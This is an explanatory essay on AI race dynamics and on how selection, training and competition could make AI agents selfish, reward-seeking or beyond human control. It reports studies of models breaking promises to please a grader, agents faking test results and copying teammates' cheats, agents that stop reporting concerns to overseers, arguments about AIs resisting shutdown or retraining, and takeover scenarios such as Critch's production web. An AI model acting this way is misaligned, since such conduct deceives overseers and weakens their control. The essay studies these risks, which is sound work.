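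Two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total progress it has made. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. While it is above, a disaster can strike at any moment, and the hazard (the rate at which a disaster tends to occur) stays the same or rises as the gap grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit rises by α for each unit of its own capability and falls by a smaller amount, β, for each unit of its rival's.

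Suppose the firms are level and exactly on the safety threshold. If both race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β. If both pace, moving forward only as fast as the threshold does, their profits grow at the lower rate of g(α − β), but there is no hazard. Pacing therefore lowers their growth rate by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is constant and greater than this difference, both firms earn more when both pace than when both race.

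If one firm is slightly ahead and its rival will race whatever it does, the leader can slow down and stay on the threshold until the rival catches up. By waiting, it gives up (1 − g)α in growth, which is more than before because the rival's progress now also reduces its profits. The leader will slow down alone only if the hazard exceeds this loss.

These two amounts are the cutoffs in Fudenberg and Koh's first theorem. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If the hazard varies, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an equivalent constant hazard, which they call the effective hazard.

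| Effective hazard | What the firms can do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Race, but not pace permanently |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Either race or pace |
| Above 1 | Pace, but not always race |

One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples has an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, so the firms care much more about early profits than late ones. For every unit of current profit, two level firms get 0.4 each if both pace and about 0.345 each if both race. Both would rather pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. A firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start. That small loss is enough to make racing the better reply.

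A low hazard leads to racing for a different reason. A firm that always races gets at least what it would if both raced, because a slower rival only leaves it better off. When the hazard is below the lower cutoff, this is more than pacing would bring, so no agreement to pace can last. If the firms also discount the future heavily enough, permanent racing is the only possible outcome, even if each can respond to everything the other has done. Both firms make more money this way than they would by pacing, but everyone else is exposed to a disaster without receiving the profits.

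A hazard that counts as low in this model can still be terrible. The model's unit of time is arbitrary. If it is a decade, the racing firms' profits grow by about 10 per cent a year, and the lower cutoff is a hazard of 5 per cent a year. A hazard of 4 per cent a year would then lead to racing, even though it implies a 33 per cent chance of disaster within ten years. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits and ignore the harm to society. Fudenberg and Koh point out that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms gave that harm any weight.

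Faster safety work also makes pacing more attractive, because firms that pace can then move faster. If g were 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and a constant hazard of 0.9 would rule out permanent racing. But firms already far above the threshold may not pause, because the systems they have built remain dangerous during a pause and profits stop growing. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the original values and a decade as the unit of time, two level firms would do better to pause than to race only if safety work could catch up within about 15 months.

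Fudenberg and Koh find that a higher hazard restrains firms, while Tan claims that a worse disaster does not, but they vary different things. Fudenberg and Koh raise the probability of a disaster while the firm's loss from it stays fixed at its remaining profits. Tan makes a disaster worse while keeping its probability fixed. Their models differ mainly in how a rival responds to restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a leader who slows down can keep the frontier safe for a while, and a rival who catches up may then choose to slow down too. In Tan's, a developer who holds back affects only who deploys, and the winner takes everything.

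### Progress that rivals cannot see

Firms can respond to each other's actions only if they can see them, and a company may have internal models well ahead of the ones it has released. Fudenberg and Koh therefore also studied firms that deploy each advance after a fixed delay, during which their rival cannot see it. A firm that secretly breaks from pacing can build a lead before its rival reacts, and if the rival then races as well, the gap never closes.

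Pacing fails however short the delay if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, and it can survive any delay if the hazard is at or above the upper cutoff. In between, it survives only if the delay is short enough, and the limit depends on the hazard. With the same values as before and a decade as the unit of time, pacing can survive a delay of about six years at a constant hazard of 0.9, but less than eleven months at 0.6. Secrecy does the most damage when the firms have only a weak reason to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay by reporting on internal progress.

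In some other models, disaster is less likely when rivals know less. Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger is lowest when no team knows any team's skill, including its own, because a leading team that knows a competitor is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. In their example with two teams at full enmity, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent when the teams know neither skill level and 67 per cent when they know both.

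In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that states racing for a dangerous military technology compete less when they discover they are far apart, but may cut corners on safety when they discover they are close. Tan expects something similar with AGI. A leader that can verify its rival is years behind can wait, but a developer that sees its rival about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system in self-defence.

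The effect of information about a rival may depend on what a developer learns. News that a rival is close to winning makes losing seem more likely. But a developer that expects early warning if a rival breaks an agreed pace can hold back without fear of falling far behind before it finds out. An inspector might provide this reassurance without causing alarm by confirming that both companies are keeping to the pace, without revealing how capable their systems are. This would be hard if the agreed pace were defined by capability.

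### When the dilemma becomes a question of trust

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses a simple model to test whether trust would be enough. Two countries each choose between developing AGI at a baseline pace and accelerating with less attention to risk. The country that develops AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

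Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25 per cent. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50 to 75 per cent, which is worth 20 on average. In general, this gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B). If c is 10, the gain exceeds c, so each country accelerates even if it is certain the other will not, and the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 30, a country that accelerates alone is worse off, and the expected payoffs are those of a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

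| | Column stays at baseline | Column accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Row stays at baseline | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| Row accelerates | 50, 10 | 30, 30 |

A country that expects the other to accelerate still does better by accelerating. It faces the danger either way, so c cancels out, as D does in Tan's model. Tan attributes the difference between the two results to timing, because Abraham and colleagues describe countries deciding whether to start a race, while he describes a race that has started. The distinction is less sharp than that, since countries already racing can reconsider. An agreement to stop together would take each from 30 to 60, but each would stop only if it thought the other was more than two-thirds likely to stop too.

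The cancellation also depends on the assumption that a second country adds no danger by accelerating, which Abraham and colleagues list among the limits of their model. If two hurried projects were more dangerous than one, a country would have some reason to hold back even after its rival had accelerated. With the figures above, it would hold back if accelerating added more than 20 to the harm it expected to suffer.

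Another assumption is that both countries agree about the risks. Suppose one country puts c at 10 and the other puts it at 30, and each knows the other's view. The less worried country accelerates whatever the other does. The more worried country knows this, so it accelerates too. Even two worried countries may race if neither knows that the other is worried. This is why Abraham and colleagues stress that countries need common knowledge of the danger and a way to verify each other's conduct.

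Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race between states to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. They start from two assumptions often used to justify the race: that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states care most about their own survival. If so, they say, racing would also make it more likely that great powers go to war, that humans lose control of the AI and that liberal democracy is undermined. A state that cares most about survival should therefore prefer an agreement to a race. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the website LessWrong, likewise disputes the common defence that if we do not build it, they will. These arguments can persuade only governments that accept the dangers. A government that fears its rival's victory but thinks loss of control unlikely would still see a prisoner's dilemma.

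Restraint may also become harder as AGI gets closer. Abraham and colleagues consider a longer game in which AGI may arrive in any round, and countries earn ordinary returns from AI until it does. Suppose that, compared with steady development, accelerating gains a country 10 if AGI arrives in the current round and loses it 2 if it does not. If the chance of arrival is 10 per cent, the expected gain is 1 and the expected loss is 1.8, so the country holds back. If the chance is 50 per cent, the expected gain is 5 and the expected loss is 1, so it accelerates. Two countries could therefore keep to a slow pace for years and then both abandon it when AGI seemed near, even if neither had changed its view of the danger.

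### More competitors and a larger prize

The number of competitors also affects the risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, and AGI becomes more likely to end in disaster. Above a critical number of firms, the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for each firm, but they race anyway. Tan's reasoning then applies to the whole industry. As Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a firm would suffer the catastrophe whether it took part or not, so it may as well try to win.

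When each firm has more resources, AGI arrives sooner. The risk of disaster falls if the number of firms is below the same critical number, because firms do more safety work as well as moving faster, but rises if it is above. A limit on computing power might therefore increase the danger in an industry with only a few firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm that credibly commits to a slower, safer approach can lead its rivals to slow down.

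Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about what one company can achieve. In his model too, rivals slow down when one lab does, but only partly, so this adds much less safety than a rule binding every lab would. He models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximise the labs' joint payoff would lengthen it to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 4 per cent.

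Gan separates two causes of this difference. The labs compete for a commercial prize, and each bears only part of the hazard its speed creates. Removing the competition for the prize first eliminates more than 90 per cent of the difference in risk. The prize accounts for less if the other cause is removed first, and its average share over both orders is 65 per cent. When Gan assumes that racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 per cent, that average falls to 44 per cent.

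Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the labs' sensitivity to the prize until the model produced the speed he had assumed, so these figures are not forecasts. He argues that the prize is important because the other motives in the model are too weak to explain that speed. At racing speed, one more month of delay would reduce the total hazard by 0.083. Impatience and indifference to the hazard borne by others would justify turning down a reduction of only 0.0075, so he attributes the rest to the prize. But labs that thought the danger was much smaller than 75 per cent might race just as fast for a smaller prize. The model leaves out this possibility because its labs all know the true risk.

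How much a lab gains by being first also matters. Gan finds that if every lab published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead and they would all slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, and rivals abroad would benefit from whatever they released. In Tan's example with a system worth 100, a developer stops wanting to deploy first only when second place is worth almost as much as first, with the follower getting more than about 44 per cent of the value.

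It is unclear how much of the real prize would go to the winner. According to Sweet (2026), in *Who'll win AI race?*, the economist Jason Furman expects being first to matter only in some areas, while the danger of AI going rogue would be shared. If Furman is right, many companies have less reason to hurry than Tan's model assumes. But a firm that wrongly believes the winner will take everything will race just as hard as if it were true.

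## How selection and training could make AI agents selfish

In those models of the race, only the developers compete, and the AI systems they build have no aims of their own. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that competition would also shape the character of the AI systems. In his view, if people keep the systems that do best and drop the others, selfish systems will gradually take over, even if nobody sets out to build them.

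### Hendrycks's evolutionary argument

The biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Individuals must differ (variation), later ones must resemble earlier ones (retention), and some kinds must multiply faster than others (differential fitness). The conditions don't require genes or living things, and Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three. Companies and armies want AI for different jobs, so they will build many kinds. Developers base new systems on old ones, or at least reuse their designs and training data. People make more copies of the systems that serve them well.

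Even a small advantage can make a trait common. Suppose 1 per cent of AI agents have some trait, and each time people replace their agents, those with the trait leave 10 per cent more copies than those without it. After 49 rounds, more than half of all agents have the trait. That would take about four years if each round lasted a month, compared with about 1,200 years if each lasted 25 years, roughly a human generation.

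Hendrycks expects the traits that give AI agents a competitive advantage to be mostly selfish. An agent that only tries not to get caught breaking the law can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and it can also break the law when that helps it. An agent that has made itself hard to switch off will outlast one that is easy to switch off. An agent that gathers money and influence will get more done for its owner. Owners who refuse to use such agents will lose to rivals who accept them, so competition selects for these agents even if no owner wants them to be selfish.

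Cooperation has also evolved in nature, and Hendrycks considers whether what caused it would protect people from AI. Animals help those that help them in return, those with a good reputation, their relatives and members of their group. He thinks that AI systems far more capable than people would gain little by trading favours with us, and that loyalty to relatives or to a group would unite AI systems with one another, perhaps against people. He also doubts that more intelligent systems would automatically treat people well. That would require moral truths that reason can discover and that favour people, and the AI would have to act on them.

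### Hamilton's rule

Biologists have an exact rule for help between relatives, named after William Hamilton. Selection favours a gene for helping when

rB > C

Here C is the number of offspring the helper loses, B is the number the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness. Roughly, r measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the same gene. It is a half for full siblings and an eighth for first cousins. Suppose a bird that gives a warning call loses one offspring on average, and the bird it warns gains three. If it warns a full sibling, rB is 1.5, which is more than C, so the gene for calling spreads. If it warns a first cousin, rB is 0.375, which is less than C, so the gene dies out.

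Among many different AI models, two copies of the same model would have a relatedness close to 1. A tendency to help one's own copies would therefore spread whenever the help benefited the recipient more than it harmed the helper. People carry no copy of an AI's traits, so their relatedness to it is 0, and no benefit to them could make up for harm to the AI.

In Hamilton's rule, C is the cost to the helper minus anything it gets back. If people respond to a helpful AI by making more copies of it, C is negative and helpfulness spreads even without relatedness. A dog shares no recent ancestor with its owner's children, yet gentleness towards children spreads among dogs because owners breed from gentle ones. The rule therefore predicts selection against an AI's kindness to people only where people do not reward it.

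### Selfish traits and selfish motives

In evolutionary arguments, a selfish trait is one that spreads its own copies at the expense of others. A trait can be selfish without any motive. For example, the lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats the ant and becomes the parasite's next host. Hendrycks uses the word in this sense when he says that an AI that takes over someone's job is often behaving selfishly, whatever its intent.

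Having such a trait does not make something a selfish agent. A chatbot might spread by flattering its users without wanting to spread or wanting anything from them. The AI that wants only to prove theorems is a selfish agent, but it would soon disappear if nobody paid for theorems.

The difference between a harmful habit and a selfish goal matters most when people try to correct the AI. A chatbot that flatters out of habit has no reason to resist retraining, but an agent with its own goal may resist if retraining threatens that goal. The spread of a harmful trait is therefore weaker evidence that AI systems will resist correction than selfish goals would be.

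### Breeding and wild evolution

Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, accepts that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but thinks only blind selection tends to produce selfishness. Dog breeding meets the same conditions, but breeders get rid of dogs that attack people, so most dogs are friendly. Biologists call an animal domesticated when people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, since many choose their own mates. Boudry, who developed the argument with the philosopher Simon Friederich, considers AI systems domesticated because designers, customers and regulators decide which ones survive. For example, when a chatbot encourages suicide, its maker hurries to correct it.

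He also denies that ruthless companies must make ruthless products. Airlines compete hard, but flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Competing states would not want selfish AI either, since it might turn on whoever built it.

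But breeders get the traits they select for, and buyers of AI may select for results more than docility. Boudry mentions that people have bred some dogs for aggression. An owner also usually finds out when their dog bites someone, whereas a company may never learn that its AI agent broke a rule.

Suppose a careful agent finishes 70 per cent of its jobs and an agent that cuts corners finishes 90 per cent. The company using the agent gains 1 from each finished job and loses 5 each time the agent is caught cutting corners. If the corner-cutting agent is caught on a share d of its jobs, it is worth 0.9 − 5d per job, compared with 0.7 for the careful one. The company does better with the corner-cutting agent whenever d is below 4 per cent. If the harm falls on strangers who cannot make the company pay, the company does better with that agent even when everyone knows the agent is cutting corners.

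Air passengers are in a better position because they choose the airline and also bear the risk of flying with it. Boudry's other example is nuclear power, which he says became very safe mainly because the public feared radiation. That fear also brought strict regulation, so the example shows that people can control what competition produces, though customers may not be able to do so alone.

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models selection by an agent's users. Each agent has many copies that follow the same policy, and in any situation a copy pursues either its task or another objective. Users judge all the copies at once and in the same way, so if every copy makes the choice that users don't reward, none survive. Suppose the other objective is to respect a limit the user has set. Each round, the rewarded copies double and the rest disappear. If a share f of the copies put the task first,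 and users reward this with probability p and reward respecting the limit otherwise, the total number of copies is multiplied by 2f with probability p and by 2(1 − f) with probability 1 − p. Over many rounds, the total grows fastest when f equals p.

If people reward finishing the task over respecting the limit 80 per cent of the time, selection favours an agent that ignores the limit equally often. In the long run, the number of its copies grows by about 21 per cent a round. An agent that always ignores the limit loses all its copies the first time people object. Selection by users therefore produces an agent that respects limits about as often as they reward it for doing so, whatever they say they want. The model assumes that the agent cannot change what people reward, but Hendrycks's worry is largely about agents that can, by deceiving or persuading their users.

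Boudry concedes that thousands of years of breeding have not removed the instinct for self-preservation from cattle and sheep, which still struggle when in danger. He also agrees with Hendrycks that superintelligent AI systems could evolve a drive to dominate if people let them compete and multiply freely. So they mostly disagree about whether people will keep control of how AI systems are copied. In early 2025, Boudry pointed out that GPT-4 was not producing GPT-5 by itself. But human control could gradually weaken as AI systems do more of the designing and training of their successors, and Hendrycks expects competition to push companies in that direction.

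### When the breeders must compete

Over a longer period, competition could also change the people doing the selecting. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The rise of agriculture may have been like this. Farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory, and hunter-gatherers moved, died or took up farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers.

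Assadi imagines a time when digital minds do most of the world's work and make most of its decisions. Competition would favour versions that concentrate better, enjoy work more or are more afraid of doing it badly, and this could gradually change what the minds value. In an extreme case suggested by Bostrom, they might stop being conscious because consciousness does not help them compete. If they later agreed to stop competing, they would choose the future according to values that competition had already changed.

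Three things might prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between states, or defences so good that a community can safely ignore its rivals. Suppose someone gives the first a 40 per cent chance, and each of the others a 40 per cent chance if the earlier ones do not happen. The chance of getting none is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent. If an evolutionary future is certain without any of them, its probability is at least that high.

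That certainty is questionable, because societies often keep practices that put them at a disadvantage. Assadi gives the example of many countries restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. Assadi suspects that the freedom to keep such practices depends on today's unusual wealth and rapid technological change, and may not last. But AI could also help people choose their future, since an AI with stable goals would not die or need a successor, and people might be able to reset it if its goals drifted. The evolutionary future Assadi describes need not be bad, and it assumes that humanity does not go extinct in the near term.

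### Learning to please the grader

Training is a much faster kind of selection, and researchers can observe it directly. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader (usually automated) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that tries to do what they intend will behave identically to one that only tries to get high scores.

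Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues found a way to tell them apart (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from four stages of a single training run that included no safety training, and trained copies of each version on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. Some copies were taught that the grader rewarded one thing and OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite, while others were taught the reverse.

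In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but then needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Changing the model's belief about the grader made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 late. Højmark and colleagues also used trivial preferences, such as for single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership or the law. When the conflict did not involve the grader, the results changed much less. Training had apparently strengthened the grader's influence in particular, rather than just making the model more responsive to authority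 in general.

The same method gave a similar result for two models that another group had trained to cheat on programming tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points in one, compared with 33 in the original model. It was only 15 points in the other, up from 2.

These results show reward-seeking, which means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, but they do not show selfishness. The late version of o3 kept its promise 91 per cent of the time when it thought the grader valued honesty, and the method does not show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a classic reward-seeker as wanting a high score only on its current task. Such a model would have no reason to care whether its copies spread, but it could still do harm if the grader made mistakes or if nobody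 was grading its work.

The o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning may therefore produce reward-seeking only under some conditions.

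One of those conditions may be varied training. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more variety makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) sets out a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, which researchers could use to test such arguments.

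Training on a wider variety of tasks could favour reward-seeking over narrower habits. Suppose a strategy becomes 1 per cent more common in each training round where it helps, and reward-seeking starts out 10,000 times rarer than a habit that helps with only one kind of task. If all 1,000 rounds use that kind of task, reward-seeking remains 10,000 times rarer. If the rounds are split equally among 100 kinds of task, each with its own habit, each habit helps in only ten rounds and grows by about 10 per cent. Reward-seeking helps in all 1,000 rounds and grows about 21,000-fold, which makes it almost twice as common as any one habit.

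This explains how reward-seeking could spread, but it says nothing about selfishness. The same calculation would favour honesty if every grader reliably rewarded it.

### Rewarding the team

Developers could instead reward AI agents for what they achieve together. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work in teams of up to nine copies, all of which received the same reward. The copies learned to help each other. During training, the share of team runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10 per cent to nearly 60 per cent.

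The team spirit did not reliably carry over to games outside the training. In a public-goods game, each player chooses how much of their money to put into a fund that benefits everyone. At training step 50, players contributed about half of what they had on average. This rose to 81 per cent at step 100, fell to 31 per cent at step 150 and returned to about half at step 200. When players could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94 and 97 per cent. In a stag hunt that needed six of the eight players to succeed, the share of players hunting stag fell from 98 to 56 per cent.

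In another game, agents on two teams could keep tokens, give them to their own team, spend them against the other team or put them in a fund for everyone. Spending against the other team fell from 56 per cent to about 2 per cent, then rose to between 10 and 12 per cent. But agents kept more for themselves, and the fund for everyone never received more than 1 per cent.

Training on shared rewards therefore made the agents neither steadily more generous nor simply selfish. In the stag hunt, they wrote more about the safety of hunting hare and no more about self-interest, which looks more like the distrust Hobbes described than greed. Zarov and colleagues did not train an agent alone on the same tasks for comparison, so something other than the shared reward may have caused these changes.

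The agents also became less likely to tell people about problems, though at every stage they refused to take control from a human committee or to join a cyberattack. At step 50 they reported a concern to an independent inspector in every run of the takeover scenario, but from step 100 they did so in at most 7 per cent of runs. In the cyberattack scenario, reports to the evaluation team fell from 77 per cent of runs to none. In a third scenario, about a dangerous product, reporting fell and then recovered. Zarov and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the agents had learned to focus on their team because nothing in training rewarded reporting to outsiders.

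### Cheating that spreads by example

AI agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another without further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on programming problems. Each problem included a faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could report the fault, or it could break its instructions and pass the test by writing code that faked the expected answer.

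When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, with nothing marked as accepted. In these networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

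This is copying, because the model was the same in each case and only what it had read differed. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives agents both permission and a method that works. Permission clearly matters, since cheating fell from 96 to 68 per cent when agents also read one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34 per cent of the agents that then saw them still cheated.

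The habit did not always last. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Susceptibility also differed between models. The first 14 experiments all used the same OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

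Even so, these teams met Lewontin's three conditions on a small scale. Some agents cheated and others did not, the shared record let later agents copy earlier ones, and the faulty test gave cheating an advantage over honest work. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes further tests that the agents cannot see. If those tests were sound, correct code would pass and faked answers would usually fail, so honest agents would have the advantage.

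## Collective failure when no single agent is selfish or misaligned

Vaid's agents broke their instructions, but some writers think people could lose control of the world even if every AI system did roughly what its owner asked and no owner wanted to harm anyone. The motive premise allows for this, since an agent's own goals may be good.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, described processes that continue regardless of which agents carry them out. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. Different people take the lead, but the group still arrives. Someone who wanted to keep one friend away from the restaurant might find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere. Critch thinks some paths to extinction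 are similar, in that fixing or shutting down one AI system or company would not be enough, and might be harder than changing the conditions they all face.

### The production web

In Critch's main story, several technology companies sell software that helps manage a business. It analyzes a company's accounts and messages, recommends more profitable decisions and soon directs the staff itself. Companies that use it heavily outcompete those that don't, so software takes over management in nearly every industry, sometimes including the chief executive's job.

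The most automated companies make deals faster and more inventively, so they increasingly trade with one another. Mining, construction and utility companies trade with new factories whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that can run with no input from companies outside it. One company in the web develops software that can do engineering, including improving the management software. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

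Banks are too slow for the web, so its companies switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they relied on. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. The courts offer little help, because competition law focuses on harm to consumers, who are enjoying plenty of cheap goods. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are a threat, their facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs, so the companies no longer have to please anyone. Their industry gradually uses up or destroys things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

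Critch changes the details of his scenario to show that they matter little. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate instead of falling behind, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But countries with looser rules then boom, and stricter countries either relax their rules or lose influence. Every version ends the same way because of competitive pressure to produce. If one company or country slows down, its rivals grow at its expense, and it must speed up again or lose influence.

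Critch recommends giving each AI system a strong preference against pushing people aside, and reducing the competitive pressure. He adds that some self-sustaining processes could protect people, such as competition between organisations to find better ways of regulating AI.

### Why the shareholders would lose out

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected that Critch had not explained why the companies stop serving their owners. A company whose AI served its shareholders would also automate, join the trading network and produce as efficiently as possible. Competition explains why it produces so much, but does not determine who gets the proceeds. The shareholders could still spend them on whatever they wanted.

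As the danger grew, such an AI would also explain the situation to the board and ask for help avoiding an outcome that was bad for everyone. If food or oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as it had worked to build factories. Christiano concluded that the companies in the story must be misaligned in the ordinary sense, and that the scenario is dangerous only to the extent that they are misaligned.

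Critch answered that the misalignment would be slight at first and that boards would knowingly let it grow. An automated chief executive initially meets the board regularly to check that its decisions match what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to hold fewer of them. The chief executive warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to agree to stop, and competition law may discourage them from trying.

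Critch also treats alignment as a matter of degree. If each decision preserves 99.99 per cent of what the shareholders care about and the losses compound, about 37 per cent is left after 10,000 decisions and almost nothing after a million. If a board meeting after every 100 decisions restored what had been lost, the loss would never exceed about 1 per cent. Critch's story therefore depends heavily on boards giving up those meetings.

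Christiano was not persuaded, because he thought that an AI that keeps the board happy while knowing its actions will lead to their deaths is a central example of misalignment. Part of the disagreement is about what the board intended. An AI that pursues a production target without foreseeing the result is doing what the board asked, but one that understands what the board would want and ignores it is misaligned, even if the board agreed to every cut in oversight.

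They also disagreed about how much a company would lose by looking after people. Christiano imagined an economy in which owners reinvest 99 per cent of their income on average, while one owner reinvests 95 per cent and spends the rest on people. He estimated that this owner's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. In a simple model where wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income reinvested, the owner's share of wealth would fall by only 31 per cent. In the same model, an owner who reinvested half would keep about 1 per cent of its original share but would be about 100 times richer than at the start.

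Critch agreed that the long-run cost of supporting people is tiny, but thought ignoring them could bring a larger advantage early on. He imagined a faction in one country that puts efficiency ahead of human values. Its automated companies make the country stronger, so a rival country lets a similar faction grow, and each step is too small to prompt negotiations. When Christiano asked why such a faction would beat people who invested just as much in order to help humanity later, Critch replied that these people would often find it easiest to fund or copy the faction.

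### Whether AI systems serving people would bargain well

Critch's story depends on the companies easily agreeing on deals that increase production but failing to agree on protecting people. Christiano asked why American and Chinese manufacturers would cooperate with each other better than their two countries could, since a company that gave its methods to foreign rivals would lose money. Critch gave the example of two monopolies that agree to charge each other less because both gain.

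That example shows that the companies can make deals, but does not explain why they would fail to make one that kept people alive. One possible reason is that protecting the atmosphere, unlike a trade, may require more than two parties. It may need nearly everyone to take part and a way to check that they do.

A commenter on Critch's post suggested a case with two AI systems that each give nine-tenths of their weight to human values and one-tenth to controlling resources. Suppose each system can hold back or grab resources. A grab moves 10 units of control from the other system to the grabber and reduces human welfare by 1. The table shows how each system values the result.

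| | Column holds back | Column grabs |
|---|---|---|
| Row holds back | 0, 0 | −1.9, 0.1 |
| Row grabs | 0.1, −1.9 | −1.8, −1.8 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, even though both systems care mostly about people. A binding agreement would raise each system's payoff from −1.8 to 0. But if each grab reduced human welfare by more than about 1.1, both would hold back without an agreement. Many small grabs could add up to a large harm, but as farmland ran out, each further grab would harm people more, and a system that noticed this would stop. Systems like these could make people much worse off, but would be unlikely to kill everyone unless they misjudged the harm.

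Other commenters thought that AI systems serving people would solve the problem themselves. Automated chief executives could foresee the danger and propose an agreement to their boards and to other companies. They could also help design AI systems better at cooperating. This solution would work only if the systems were good at bargaining before the dangerous competition began, or at least before it became irreversible.

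Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, expected governments to intervene because honest AI advisers would warn leaders that everyone, including them, was about to die. The few leading powers could then negotiate with one another and force companies to slow down. He compared their motive to the one that has prevented nuclear war, which is stronger than the motive to limit climate change. He added that intervention might fail if AI let small companies or countries match the great powers first.

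Critch still thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance this century that two or more cultures would keep loosening their control of AI until humanity died out. He put the chance of a takeover by a single AI at no more than about 3 per cent. Both figures were personal judgements rather than calculations, and he said they were well below his estimates from three years earlier.

Christiano thought that making each AI system serve its owner well would remove most of the danger Critch described. But he also thought commercial incentives might not produce enough alignment, because companies might be satisfied with systems that only appeared to do a good job.

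### Gradual disempowerment

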